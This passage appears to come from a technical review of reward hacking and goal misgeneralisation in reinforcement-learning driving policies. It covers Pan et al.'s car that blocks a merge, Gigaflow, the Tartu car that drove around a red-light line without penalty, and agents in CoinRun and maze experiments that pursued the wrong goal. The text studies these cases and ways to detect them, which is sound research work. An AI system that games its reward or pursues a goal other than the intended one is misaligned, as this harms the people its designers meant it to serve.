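Here P̄ and R̄ are the averages of the two rewards under the base policy, and σ_P and σ_R are their standard deviations. If r is 1, the two rewards rise and fall together exactly, and if r is 0, they have no linear relationship. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower expected true return than the base policy.

Joar Skalse and others proposed a much stricter definition in 2022. Under that earlier definition, a proxy was unhackable only if no amount of optimisation could lower the true reward, and almost nothing qualified except the true reward multiplied by a constant. A proxy can correlate with the true reward and still differ from it by any amount in situations that the base policy never reaches. Hard optimisation tends to lead to those situations, and the correlation then breaks down.

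Whether a car counts as hacking its reward depends on the base policy it is compared with. A car that avoids a red-light penalty by swerving into the oncoming lane could still be better overall than a base policy that crashes every day, and by this definition it would not be hacking. The definition also requires someone to write down the true reward. Researchers can do that in a simulation, where they invent both the true reward and the one used in training, but nobody has a complete true reward for driving on public roads.

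### The car that blocked a merge

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) gives an example that later studies reuse. Simulated human drivers, who follow the IDM, travel along a highway while other cars join from a ramp. A learned policy controls the acceleration of a few cars. It observes only the positions and speeds of these cars and of the cars directly ahead of and behind them. The goal is to keep journeys short and acceleration gentle, but the reward uses the average speed of all the cars instead of journey time.

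Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks learned to stop on the ramp and never merge. The highway cars, which greatly outnumbered those on the ramp, then didn't have to slow down, so the average speed rose while the people on the ramp stayed stuck.

Average speed and average journey time agree in ordinary traffic, where the cars all move at similar speeds, but they can disagree when one car stops. Suppose ten cars, including one that has merged from a ramp, cover 1 km at 25 m/s. The average speed is 25 m/s and each trip takes 40 seconds. If the merging car stops on the ramp instead, the other nine can drive at 30 m/s, and the average speed rises to 27 m/s. Those nine trips now take 33 seconds each, but if the tenth car waits for ten minutes, the average across all ten trips is at least 90 seconds. A stopped car can lower the average speed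 by only a limited amount, but its journey time grows for as long as it waits.

Pan and colleagues tested nine faulty rewards in four simulations, which also covered an epidemic, insulin dosing and a video game. Five of the nine led to policies with a low true reward. In four of those five, the true reward fell suddenly once the network passed a certain size. The traffic faults were of three kinds:

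- a wrong weight, such as too small a penalty for changing lanes
- a wrong measure, such as speed in place of journey time
- too narrow a scope, such as monitoring speed only near the merge

Each of these examples caused a sudden drop, although setting the acceleration penalty too low did no harm. A developer who tests a reward on a small network may therefore see good driving, then find that the full-sized network blocks the ramp. Letting the policy choose its acceleration more precisely had a similar effect in the traffic simulation. The proxy reward stayed about the same, but the true reward fell.

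Laidlaw and colleagues repeated the merge experiment with a standard model of human driving as the base policy. Average speed correlated clearly with journey time under that policy, but training on speed produced a policy whose true reward was about 25 times worse than the base policy's. Pan and colleagues had found a negative correlation in their version, but they measured it on policies taken from early and late in training. Whether a reward looks reasonable can therefore depend on which policies are used to measure the correlation.

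### Staying close to acceptable driving

If hacks lie in situations that the base policy rarely reaches, one remedy is to penalise the trained policy for going there. Laidlaw and colleagues maximise

J(π, P) − λ√χ², where λ = σ_P √(1 − r²).

The first term is the expected proxy return. The second measures how far the trained policy's mix of situations and actions has moved from the base policy's. To compute χ², the method divides the share of time the trained policy spends in each combination of situation and action by the base policy's share, averages this ratio over the trained policy's driving, and subtracts 1. A weaker correlation makes λ larger, which keeps the policy closer to the base.

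Suppose human drivers spend 1% of their time stationary on a ramp and the trained policy spends 10%, but it divides the rest of its time among other behaviours in the same proportions as human drivers do. Then χ² is 0.82. If human drivers spend only 0.1% of their time stationary on the ramp, χ² is 9.8. Because the penalty is proportional to the square root of χ², it is about three and a half times as large in the second case for the same behaviour.

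A common alternative compares only the actions that the two policies would choose in each situation. That can miss a hack that builds up gradually. A car that brakes slightly harder than a human at every step on the ramp never does anything very unusual, but it ends up parked there. In the traffic simulation, Laidlaw and colleagues obtained these median results from five training runs:

| Training | True reward, in thousands (closer to 0 is better) |
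|---|---|
| None: the base policy | −2.28 |
| Proxy only | −57.38 |
| Proxy, with actions close to the base policy's | −1.29 |
| Proxy, with situations and actions close to the base policy's | −1.15 |
| True reward | −0.93 |

Both penalties prevented the hack and improved on the base policy. But the researchers picked the strength of each penalty by looking at the true reward, which a developer wouldn't have.

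Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, drop the assumption that one particular true reward lies behind the proxy. They consider every reward function that has correlation r with the proxy, work out which one would make the current policy look worst, and train the policy to do well on that one. If m is the policy's gain in average proxy reward over the base policy, in standard deviations, the gain in true reward is at least

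r·m − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − m²).

For a policy with m = 1 and χ² = 2, an r of 0.9 guarantees a true reward at least 0.46 standard deviations above the base policy's, compared with 0.43 from the earlier formula. If r is 0.3, the true reward could be up to 0.65 standard deviations below the base policy's, so improvement is no longer guaranteed. When the proxy is weakly correlated with the true reward, a policy can therefore differ only a little from the base policy and still be certain to be better.

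In tests that included the merge, this method gave better worst-case results than the method of Laidlaw and colleagues and was competitive on the true reward. Both methods use a second network to estimate how unusual a situation is. Part of the improvement arose because the earlier implementation trained that network too little, so the policy still entered situations that the base policy never reached.

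Another version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known quantities, such as speed, acceleration and the gap between cars. It then finds the weights under which the policy would score worst, which shows designers which term is easiest to exploit. The advantage shrinks when the true reward depends on a quantity that isn't on the list, as in the merge task, where the proxy omits journey time.

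Choosing r remains difficult, because nobody can measure the correlation with a true reward that hasn't been written down. Setting r too low makes the policy overcautious, while setting it too high means assuming that the training reward tracks the true reward more closely than it does. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to pick the best value. They tried several and kept the one with the best worst-case return, which was 0.3 for traffic.

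### Gigaflow: many rewards and 1.6 billion kilometres

Gigaflow relies on experience instead of a base policy. One training run covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on a single machine. Most of that driving is uneventful, so Gigaflow discards the roughly 80% of steps whose outcome the critic predicted well and trains on the rest.

The reward has nine terms, most of them with the random weights mentioned earlier. The network receives the weights of the road user it is controlling as inputs, along with that road user's view of the road, so it learns to drive under a range of rewards. After training, engineers choose the weights they want. Lowering the weight for red lights, for example, makes the car more likely to run them. Engineers can therefore correct some behavior without retraining, as long as the new weights are within the trained range, but they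 still have to retrain the network to add a term that was missing from the reward.

The table lists the main terms for Gigaflow and for the later system from Tartu, which follows the same approach. The weight w is random, v is the car's speed in m/s, and the ranges are those used in training.

| Event | Gigaflow | Tartu |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint on the route | +1 | +0.25 |
| Collision | −(w + 0.1v), w from 0 to 3 | −w(1 + 0.1v), w from 0 to 1 |
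| Leaving the road | −w, w from 0 to 3 | −w(1 + 0.1v), w from 0 to 1 |
| Crossing a stop line on red | −w, w from 0 to 1 | −w, w from 0 to 1 |
| Harsh acceleration, per step | −w for each limit exceeded, w from 0 to 0.1 | −w, w from 0 to 0.01 |
| Moving along the lane at over 2.5 m/s | up to +0.0025 per second | up to +0.0025 per second |
| Passing a stop sign without stopping | no term listed | 0 |

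Both systems also have small terms for keeping to the lane and facing the right way. (The main text on Gigaflow mentions a penalty for running stop signs, but its detailed list of rewards covers only red lights.)

These penalties are small. With the strictest weight, a Gigaflow car that crashes at 10 m/s loses 4 points, which is the reward for four waypoints. After the first, waypoints are at most 200 metres apart, so the car could earn the points back within 800 metres. By the indifference-point calculation, a car that crashed about once per kilometre would still score roughly as well as a parked one. The trained policy is far safer than that. A crash rarely helps a car reach its next waypoint, so with enough practice even a modest penalty is enough to teach the car to avoid crashes. The size of the penalty matters more when taking a risk helps the car make progress, as when it squeezes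 past a cyclist.

Without training on the benchmarks' own data, the policy beat the best earlier results on CARLA, nuPlan (93.8 against 92.2) and Waymax, a simulator that reconstructs scenes recorded by Waymo's cars. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also examined each of its collisions. In Waymax it had 187 in 44,097 scenes, and they judged that the policy caused five of these and could have avoided those five. Most of the others happened because a simulated driver swerved into the car or because two road users already overlapped when the scene began. The developers made these judgements themselves, but they published videos of the incidents.

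For a longer test, the researchers filled the simulator with copies of the policy. On average, a car drove over 3 million km, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, before it hit anything or left the road. US drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash, and an estimate for San Francisco is as low as 24,800 km. The comparison favours the policy in several ways. Every car had cautious weights, the researchers removed the random disturbances used in training, and the policy made decisions 15 times a second instead of about three. Each car also perceived the others as 10 cm larger on every side. But the simulator counted every contact, while the police record only some. The test shows that the policy cooperates extremely well with careful copies of itself, and is only weak evidence of how it would drive among people.

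A much shorter reward can also work well. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) used a reward that gave 1 point for reaching the destination and subtracted 0.75 for a collision and 0.75 for leaving the road. Cars could keep driving after a crash, so a car that hit something and then reached its destination still earned 0.25 points, more than a parked car. After a day of training on one graphics processor, the cars nevertheless reached 99.8% of their destinations in 10,000 unseen scenes, and about 0.4% collided. The scenes lasted only nine seconds, however. The reward also had no terms for traffic lights or lanes, so these figures do not measure whether the cars obeyed traffic rules.

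In *TerraZero*, Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) criticise Gigaflow's training world for having only a small set of artificial maps and no roadworks, crash scenes or jaywalkers. Their self-play system generates these situations on maps of real cities. To their knowledge, the resulting policy is the first fully learned one to rank first on both the standard nuPlan test and InterPlan, which tests rare and difficult interactions.

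### What went wrong in Tartu

In August 2026, Sisask and colleagues reported an attempt to build a similar system for real cars in Tartu. Their training map covers 436 km of lanes. Their networks had about a tenth of Gigaflow's parameters, and the one they analysed most closely was trained on 57 years of driving. For the tests, they set every reward weight to its maximum. The CARLA figures below are driving scores out of 100, and the earlier CARLA results come from reruns by Gigaflow's developers.

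| Test | Best earlier result | Gigaflow | Tartu |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, Leaderboard routes | 90 | 93 | 29 |
| CARLA, LAV routes | 92 | 99 | 17 |
| CARLA, Longest6 routes | 83 | 92 | 23 |
| Waymax | at most 94.3 | 99.2 | 96.4 |

The car's CARLA scores were low, and violations of traffic rules accounted for much of the gap. Across all three sets of routes, the car collided with other vehicles 15 times and with a pedestrian once, broadly in line with Gigaflow, and it completed between 67% and 84% of the average route.

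The researchers watched recordings of 110 red-light violations. In 16% of them, the car exploited a loophole. The simulator represents a red light as a coloured line across the lane entering the intersection and penalises a car for crossing the line. The line does not extend across the oncoming lane, so the car moved into that lane, drove around the line and entered the intersection on red without a penalty.

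The reward did discourage this. At the weights used in the tests, a car facing against its lane loses up to 0.25 points per second. But it loses 1 point for crossing the red line, so it loses less by taking a detour of under four seconds. For half the cars in training, the weight on facing the right way was no more than a tenth of the maximum, so they lost almost nothing by taking the detour, and the habit may have carried over to cars with higher weights.

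The other 84% of violations came from the mismatch between the training rule and CARLA's stricter one, so these cars had learned the rule their designers gave them. Gigaflow had very few violations of either kind, even though its lights and penalties worked in much the same way, as far as Sisask and colleagues can tell. They cannot explain the difference.

Stop signs were a simpler case, because the reward had no term for them. The Tartu map does not distinguish stop signs from yield signs, which are far more common there, so the designers treated them all as yield signs and did not penalise a car for driving past. They classified 117 stop-sign violations in CARLA:

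- In 62%, the car had no other vehicle to give way to.
- In 24%, it stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign.
- In 14%, it did not stop and created a dangerous situation.

The car seemed to yield most of the time when it mattered. To test whether it responded to the stop lines, the researchers set up 63 encounters in Tartu between a car on a main road and a car arriving from a side road with a stop line. None ended in a collision, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of them. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the network and reran the encounters, the outcome changed in only one. The cars were apparently avoiding each other without regard to priority, which works when both run the same policy, but a human driver on the main road would expect the other car to wait.

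The car was also inconsistent with pedestrians at crosswalks. When a pedestrian stood waiting, the car stopped in 39% of 64 scenarios. When the pedestrian was already walking across, it stopped in 14%, passed behind the pedestrian in 71% and cut in front in 15%. The reward included a penalty for hitting someone but nothing for letting them cross. Simulated pedestrians also follow fixed paths, so passing close behind one is safe in training, but a real pedestrian might hesitate or step back.

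The car learned some driving conventions without a specific reward for them. In 128 tests that started it in the wrong lane for its turn, it turned from the wrong lane only once, but it often changed lanes just one to three seconds before a left turn.

The random weights let the researchers test whether a higher penalty would make cars leave the road less often, by comparing cars with different penalties in the same training run. Cars with a very low weight left the road more often, but above a weight of 0.25, on a scale up to 1, the frequency stayed flat. Sisask and colleagues suggest that beyond very low weights a car gains little by hitting the road's edge. If so, the remaining incidents are mistakes. Recordings from Waymax support this, since common failures there included driving too close to the edge and turning away from it so sharply that the rear of the car hit it. Raising the penalty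 cannot correct a mistake that the policy already loses points for and has not learned to avoid.

Collisions followed a different pattern because one careless driver is enough to cause one. Cars with a collision weight below 0.1 were involved in 49% of crashes, although only 19% of pairs would include such a car if weights were spread evenly between 0 and 1. The other car's weight made little difference.

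### A procedure for finding loopholes

The Tartu failures looked alike in the score, where each appeared as a violation, but they had different causes and need different repairs. Engineers can separate them by comparing drives in pairs:

1. Watch the failures, and pick them with a measure other than the training reward. The detour around the red line earned no penalty in training and came to light only because CARLA applied a different rule. Watch some high-scoring drives as well, since a blocked merge involves no crash.
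2. Rule out faults in the simulator. Gigaflow's developers found that once crashes became rare, software bugs caused a large share of those that remained. Some cars had "left the road" through gaps in the map less than a millimetre wide.
3. Write a corrected version of the drive that changes only the bad manoeuvre, for example by having the car wait at the light and then continue as before.
4. Score both versions with the exact training reward, including the discount factor and the rules for ending a drive, and list the points from each term.
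5. Compare the totals. If the bad drive scores higher, the reward has a loophole. If the two are about equal, a term is probably missing. If the corrected drive scores higher, the reward is right about this pair and the policy has failed to learn it.

The table below gives the comparison for the red light, using the Tartu weights from the tests. The other figures are invented: the car passes a waypoint every 5 seconds, the light stays red for 8 seconds, the discount factor is 0.99 per tenth of a second, and the detour puts the car in the oncoming lane for half a second. The table omits the small terms for lane position. The last column adds a 1-point penalty for driving through the intersection on red, which Sisask and colleagues propose as a fix.

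| Drive | Discounted waypoints | Penalties | Total | Total after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, then continue | 0.17 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Go around the line | 0.38 | −0.13 | 0.26 | −0.74 |
| Cross the line on red | 0.38 | −1 | −0.62 | −1.62 |

The detour scores higher than waiting, so the reward has a loophole, which the new penalty closes. But comparing a single pair of behaviors can mislead. If the car needed a full second in the oncoming lane, the detour would total only 0.13, less than waiting. Engineers should therefore vary the timing, the speed and the length of the red light before concluding that a reward is sound.

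Each repair has its own price, on top of retraining and testing again:

| Repair | Where it fits | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise the exploited behaviour | The detour around the red line | The new rule needs care: it would also punish a car that entered on green, unless the simulator records when each car entered |
| Reward the outcome itself | Average speed in place of journey time | The outcome may be known only at the end of a trip, which makes learning slower |
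| Add the missing term | Stop signs | Someone has to mark which lines on the map are stop signs |
| Copy the test's rule into training | The 84% of red-light violations | Little work, but the policy also learns any flaws in the test |
| Raise a penalty | The bad drive wins by a small margin | Almost nothing if the weights are inputs, but it may change little or make the car too timid |
| Train for longer or enlarge the network | The corrected drive already scores higher | More computing, and a stronger policy may find loopholes that a weaker one missed |
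| Stay close to a trusted policy | Nobody can state the true reward | A trusted policy has to exist, and the new one cannot differ much from it |

For some behaviour, such as yielding at a line, none of these methods works. Sisask and colleagues have not found a general way to compute whether a car has yielded, so they cannot reward yielding directly. They suggest learning it from human driving instead.

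Wu and colleagues' *TerraZero* uses the same rule for training and testing, which prevents mismatches like the one in Tartu. But if a car learns to get around that rule, the test won't catch it. At least one check should therefore be independent of the reward, even if it is only a person watching videos.

Pan and colleagues built detectors that compare a new policy's actions with those of a trusted one and raise an alarm if they differ too much. On policies trained to maximise average speed at the merge, the best detector gave a problematic policy a higher alarm score than an acceptable one 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Another detector achieved 53%. At that level of accuracy, alarms can help decide which policies to look at first, but policies that don't raise one should still be checked.

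## Telling what the policy pursues from what it was rewarded for

If a corrected version of a bad drive scores higher than the original, the reward function ranked the two correctly, but the policy still drove badly. The policy may lack skill, like the Tartu cars that clipped the road's edge. But it can also skilfully pursue a different goal from the one its designers rewarded, because doing so earned just as much reward in training.

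Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, and it can occur even when the reward is perfect. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) contrasts it with goal misspecification, where the training objective does not capture what the designers intended, and notes that one system can have both problems. The Tartu cars that drove around the red line had a misspecified reward, and a better reward could have stopped them.

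### A car that copies the car ahead

Suppose a car learns to drive in a simulator where it always reaches junctions behind a law-abiding car, and has right of way whenever that car does. The reward gives 1 point for getting through a junction and subtracts 1 for running a red light or failing to give way. The policy could learn to check the lights and the other traffic, or it could learn to go whenever the car ahead goes. Both habits earn full points in the simulator, and copying may be easier to learn because it depends on the motion of one nearby vehicle. On a real street, the light sometimes turns red just after the car ahead has crossed, and a policy that copies that car runs the red light.

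A larger penalty for running red lights cannot stop the policy from copying the car ahead if the light never changes between the two cars in training, because the penalty never applies. If the light changes between them at 1 junction in 1,000, copying loses 1 point there, or 0.001 points per junction on average. Ordinary variation between drives can easily hide such a small difference. If the light changes between the cars at 1 junction in 50 in a real city, the policy runs a red light at 2% of junctions.

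### Experiments in games and mazes

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of agents pursuing a goal other than the one they were rewarded for. They used PPO, the algorithm behind many driving projects, to train agents on simple video games with computer-generated levels. In CoinRun, a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin, and the only reward is 10 points for reaching it. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

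*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a closer parallel to the car at the junction. An agent in a simulated 3D world had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed between episodes. It gained reward for visiting the correct next sphere and lost reward for visiting a wrong one. During training, a partner bot often visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the partner with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following and did far worse than a policy that moved at random, although it received its own past rewards as an input and could in principle have noticed the losses. The reward did not depend on following the partner, but a separate part of the training taught the agent to predict where its partner was.

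The table adds three more tasks from Langosco and colleagues and one, with apples and monsters, from Shah and colleagues.

| Task | Training | Test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the cheese in a maze | Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
| Find a yellow line in a maze | The goal is both yellow and a line | A red line and a yellow gem | Chose the gem 89% of the time |
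| Open chests with keys | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |
| Collect apples, avoid monsters | 25 steps, with monsters nearly always present | 200 steps, most of them after the monsters have gone | Kept collecting shields it no longer needed |

Shah and colleagues apply the term only when the agent's behaviour fits some other goal even though it could perform the intended task with very little or no extra training. When they turned the sphere agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which they count as a failure of capability. Their definition concerns only behaviour and does not require the network to represent a goal or desire anything.

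Langosco and colleagues give a more mathematical definition. It compares the probability of the agent's path if the agent were pursuing some goal with the path's probability if the agent were following fixed rules. In a small grid world, this calculation gave a probability of over 99.9% that an agent heading for the goal's old position was pursuing a goal, and about 7% for one that got stuck. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that neither group formally defines how low a reward has to be to count as failure. For a car, someone would have to set that threshold, for example as a rate of red-light violations.

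More varied training often helped. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure in CoinRun, and training on episodes of 100 steps stopped the agent from collecting shields it didn't need. But in the maze with cheese, the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear anywhere within quite a large region around it. A driving policy might need only a few training junctions where the car ahead is a bad guide, but designers would have to think of including them.

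The critic, the network that predicts returns during training, was a poor guide to what the policy pursued. In CoinRun, its predictions were highest near the wall at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference to them. The researchers then made the wall passable. If the policy had been pursuing high predicted returns, it would have stopped at the wall, but it ran straight through all 114 times it reached it.

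### Later work, including driving

Varying the training situations at random does not always prevent the problem. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) finds that agents trained this way in grid worlds still learned the wrong goal. It traces the problem to maximising the average return, and proposes minimising the largest regret instead. Regret is the gap between the best possible return in a situation and the return that the policy gets:

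regret(π, s) = best possible return in s − return of π in s.

At the junction, copying the car ahead lowers the average return by only 0.001 points, so a policy with a nearly optimal average can still be one that copies. Its regret when the light changes between the two cars is a full point, however rarely that happens. The paper proves that an approximately optimal policy can misgeneralise under the average but not under minimax regret. In its experiments, regret-based methods were more robust, although they did not always find the policy with the smallest maximum regret. They are also limited to situations the simulator can generate.

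Another approach is to train a policy that people can read. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trained a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the scene, in a grid world where the goal and a patch of lava never moved. The researchers could see from the tree that it had not learned to look for the goal, and tests with a moved goal confirmed this. The agent got stuck, however, which Shah and colleagues might call a failure of capability. A tree small enough to read is also unlikely to be able to drive through a city.

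The clearest driving evidence comes from *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026), which tested seven learned driving systems on 100 pairs of short routes in the CARLA simulator. Each pair has an original route and an altered one with the same location and traffic but one difference, such as the appearance of an obstacle. The systems' success rate was on average 22.8% lower on the altered routes. The success rate of a rule-based planner that the researchers had adapted to the new scenarios fell by only 1.8%, so the altered routes were drivable.

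Tests at roadworks showed most clearly what some systems had learned to respond to. PlanT 2.0, a learned planner that receives the exact positions of objects, scored 100 out of 100 at ordinary roadworks and 0 when the researchers removed the traffic cones but left the large warning sign. It also swerved around a mailbox on the centre line that did not block its path, apparently because the mailbox stood where a cone normally would. TransFuser++, which uses a camera and a laser scanner, fell from 33 to 0 when the researchers removed the main warning sign. In another scenario, an emergency vehicle takes the tested car's right of way. Replacing the emergency vehicle with an ordinary car noticeably increased collisions for PlanT 2.0 and another system, and both seemed to have learned that only emergency vehicles take their right of way.

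PlanT 2.0 is the more informative case, because a failure to detect objects cannot explain its results. But these systems learned mainly by imitating demonstrations, so *Fail2Drive* doesn't measure how often a policy trained on rewards makes the same mistake. Researchers call a related error in imitation learning causal confusion. The games and mazes don't measure this rate for reward-trained policies either, because Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to produce the failure.

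### Does a policy seek reward?

In CoinRun, the agents earned reward only for getting the coin, yet they ran to the end of the level. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, has argued more generally that reward shapes a policy, but the policy need not seek reward. A question on an online forum, *when is reward ever the optimization target*, contrasts this argument with a reply by the pseudonymous writer gwern.

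Turner's argument concerns algorithms like PPO, which use reward only to adjust the network's weights. If a car merges into a wide gap and earns a point, training strengthens whatever computation led to the merge, such as a response to wide gaps. Training could strengthen a computation about reward only if the network already had one, and little would lead a network that receives only positions, speeds and a route to form one. Turner therefore sees a reward function as determining which computations training strengthens, not as describing the policy's goal.

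In reply to the objection that selecting for high reward should produce policies that seek reward, Turner argues that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. At the junction, that includes copying the car ahead. Turner, like Langosco and colleagues, compares this to evolution, which favoured people who left many descendants, even though people tend to care more about things like food and love.

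Gwern thinks reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. The case is strongest for programs that predict the results of possible actions as they run and choose the action with the highest predicted reward. Others think the dispute is partly about wording. They say that the training algorithm maximises expected return, but that this doesn't settle what the finished policy pursues. Turner has since conceded that language models know about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen reasoning about it. This could matter for driving systems built on language models.

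It makes little difference for a network like the one in Tartu whether a policy could literally seek reward, because the network receives no reward on the road and has no score to tamper with. In practice, it matters more whether engineers can predict how the network will drive from the reward function alone. If Turner is right, they also have to examine which situations the training covered and what else coincided with reward in them.

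In a cost-based planner, by contrast, an error in the cost function directly affects the planner's choices. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that better predictions can make such a system worse if its goal is wrong, because it plans more competently towards that goal. For example, a planner that assigns too low a cost to passing close to cyclists could use more accurate forecasts to pass them even more closely.

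### How three rewards changed what a network attended to

If engineers cannot tell from the reward function what a policy has learned, they might look inside the network. *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues, June 2026) compares three driving agents with the same network design and training data but different rewards. The network receives 280 items describing the scene: 200 points on the road, 40 records of nearby road users, 25 of traffic lights, 10 points on the route and 5 records of the car itself. An attention layer gives each item a weight and combines the items in those proportions. The weights add up to 100%, so more weight on one item leaves less for the rest.

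The researchers recorded these weights in 50 scenes from Waymo's data, each lasting up to eight seconds. The agent with the basic reward drove in only three of them.

| Reward | Terms at each step | Attention to route | Attention to road | Attention to other road users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | −1 each for a collision, leaving the road and running a red light | 7.1% | 63.2% | – |
| Minimal | Basic, plus 0.2 for progress and −0.2 for leaving the route | 33.5% | 42.7% | 4.2% |
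| Complete | Minimal, plus 0.2 for comfort, −0.1 for speeding and up to −0.2 for a short time to collision | 16.4% | 52.1% | 5.6% |

The penalty for a short time to collision starts at 1.5 seconds and grows as the time shrinks, reaching 0.1 points per step at 0.75 seconds. The researchers suggest that this penalty teaches the network to watch other road users even when nothing is wrong. In 16 of the 26 scenes with enough calm driving to compare, the agent with the complete reward gave other road users more attention during calm periods than the agent with the minimal reward. The difference averaged 151% across those 16 scenes and was absent or reversed in the other ten.

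Attention to other road users also tended to rise with collision risk. With the complete reward, the correlation between the two within a scene averaged 0.29 across the 31 scenes where risk varied enough to measure it. Pooling all moments from all scenes gave a correlation of only 0.09, because scenes differ in their usual levels of both risk and attention.

These results fit the idea that reward terms influence which inputs a network uses, but the evidence is limited. The researchers analysed only one agent per reward, so they can't tell how much two agents trained on the same reward would differ by chance. The complete reward added three terms at once, so it is hard to attribute any difference to the collision-time penalty in particular. The agents also drove differently and so faced different dangers in the same scene. The basic agent crashed in two of its three scenes but scored about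 97% on the wider benchmark, so those scenes were not typical.

Attention weights are also weak evidence of what a policy pursues. The weights in this study come from the network's first attention layer, and later layers may not use its output. Benabdelouahad and colleagues claim only that reward shapes attention, not that attention explains the agents' decisions. A network that attends heavily to the car ahead at a junction might be copying that car or just avoiding a collision with it.

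### Traces of an earlier objective

Designers sometimes change the reward during training, for example by starting with a milder crash penalty and increasing it later. The finished policy may still behave in ways that the earlier reward encouraged.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in small mazes. They trained 12 agents to reach one kind of object, such as a red cross, and then trained copies of each to reach another, which gave 108 agents. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, many of them unseen in training, and recorded which one it reached first. Agents still favoured features of the first goal after the second stage of training, even when those features had played no part in that stage.

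The researchers explain this with a simple model. Each colour and shape has a value, the value of an object is the sum of the two, and training raises the goal's value until it reaches a fixed level. Take that level to be 1 and let all features start at 0 and learn equally fast. Training on a red cross then gives red and cross 0.5 each. If the second goal is a red ring, red already contributes 0.5, so red and ring share the remaining 0.5:

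| Feature | After the red cross | After the red ring | Trained only on the red ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ring | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

This agent would tend to choose a blue cross over a blue ring, although its latest training rewarded only rings. The shared colour has gained value, so the ring shape has gained less. If the training stages came in the opposite order, the agent would prefer the ring.

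The full model also allows some features to be learned faster than others. On a larger set of 298 agents, it predicted which of two objects an agent preferred with 88% accuracy. A version that used only the last stage of training reached 77%, and one that used both stages but not their order reached 87%. An agent's earlier training therefore affected its preferences a good deal, though the order of the stages usually made little difference.

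Brown and Young used one type of network and trained each agent only once, and they note that much longer training might weaken the effect. The idea that a driving policy would keep traces of an early reward in the same way is conjecture. In the mazes without distracting objects, the second stage of training never showed the agent its old goal, so nothing taught it to stop valuing that goal. But a higher crash penalty discourages old driving habits whenever they cause a crash. If traces survive in a car, they are most likely to appear in situations that the later training seldom covered.

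### Tests that separate the causes

Langosco and colleagues point out that a policy exploiting a misspecified reward scores highly on that reward, while one that has learned the wrong goal scores poorly on it once conditions change. A good first step is therefore to compare the failure with a corrected drive, as in the procedure for finding loopholes. The tests in the table, which use the example of the car that ran a red light behind another car, then help to identify what the policy responds to.

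| Test | What to do | What the result suggests | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change one cue | Repeat the red light with and without a car ahead that crosses | If the policy stops only when alone, it is copying | Removing the car also changes the view and the spacing |
| Hide one input | Remove the car ahead from the network's inputs but leave it in the simulation | If the policy now stops, its decision depended on that car | The network may behave oddly because it never lacked this input in training |
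| Move to a new town | Run the same policy on unfamiliar roads | A large drop shows that it relied on something local | Many things change at once, so the cause stays unknown |
| Leave out the early stage | Train other policies on the final reward alone | A consistent difference points to a trace of the earlier reward | Training runs differ by chance, so each version needs several |

The hidden-stop-line test in Tartu hides an input, and *Fail2Drive* changes one cue at a time. If the policy turns out to be copying the car ahead, a little extra training at junctions where copying would be a mistake can show whether it also lacks skill. If it corrects itself quickly, it probably had the ability already, and the designers can keep the reward and add more such junctions to the training.

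Engineers can only vary the cues they think of, and any simulator keeps many things constant without anyone noticing. Shah and colleagues discuss training several networks that all do well on the training data and handing control to a person when they disagree. In a car, disagreement could instead trigger slower driving. But the car could then slow down or stop too often, and disagreement gives no warning if all the networks have learned to copy the car ahead.

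## Using human driving as part of the objective

Recordings of human driving contain many habits, such as yielding or leaving a large enough gap when merging, that are hard to reward directly because drivers follow them without being able to state them as a formula. Developers can train a policy solely to copy the recordings, use them to restrain a policy that learns from reward, or try to work out a reward from them.

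### What imitation measures

The simplest method is behaviour cloning. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) traces its use in driving to ALVINN, an early network that turned camera images into steering commands. Training adjusts the network to raise the average of

log π(a | s)

over all recorded pairs of a situation s and the action a that the driver took. Put the other way round, every recorded moment has a cost of −log π(a | s). If the network gives the recorded action a probability of 0.9, the cost is 0.11. At a probability of 0.1, it is 2.3.

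This loss does not depend on the consequences of an action. Suppose a driver brakes for a child who runs into the road, and on another day slows slightly on an empty road. A policy that gives each of these actions a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11 in both cases, although acting differently the other 10% of the time could kill the child in the first case and would hardly matter in the second.

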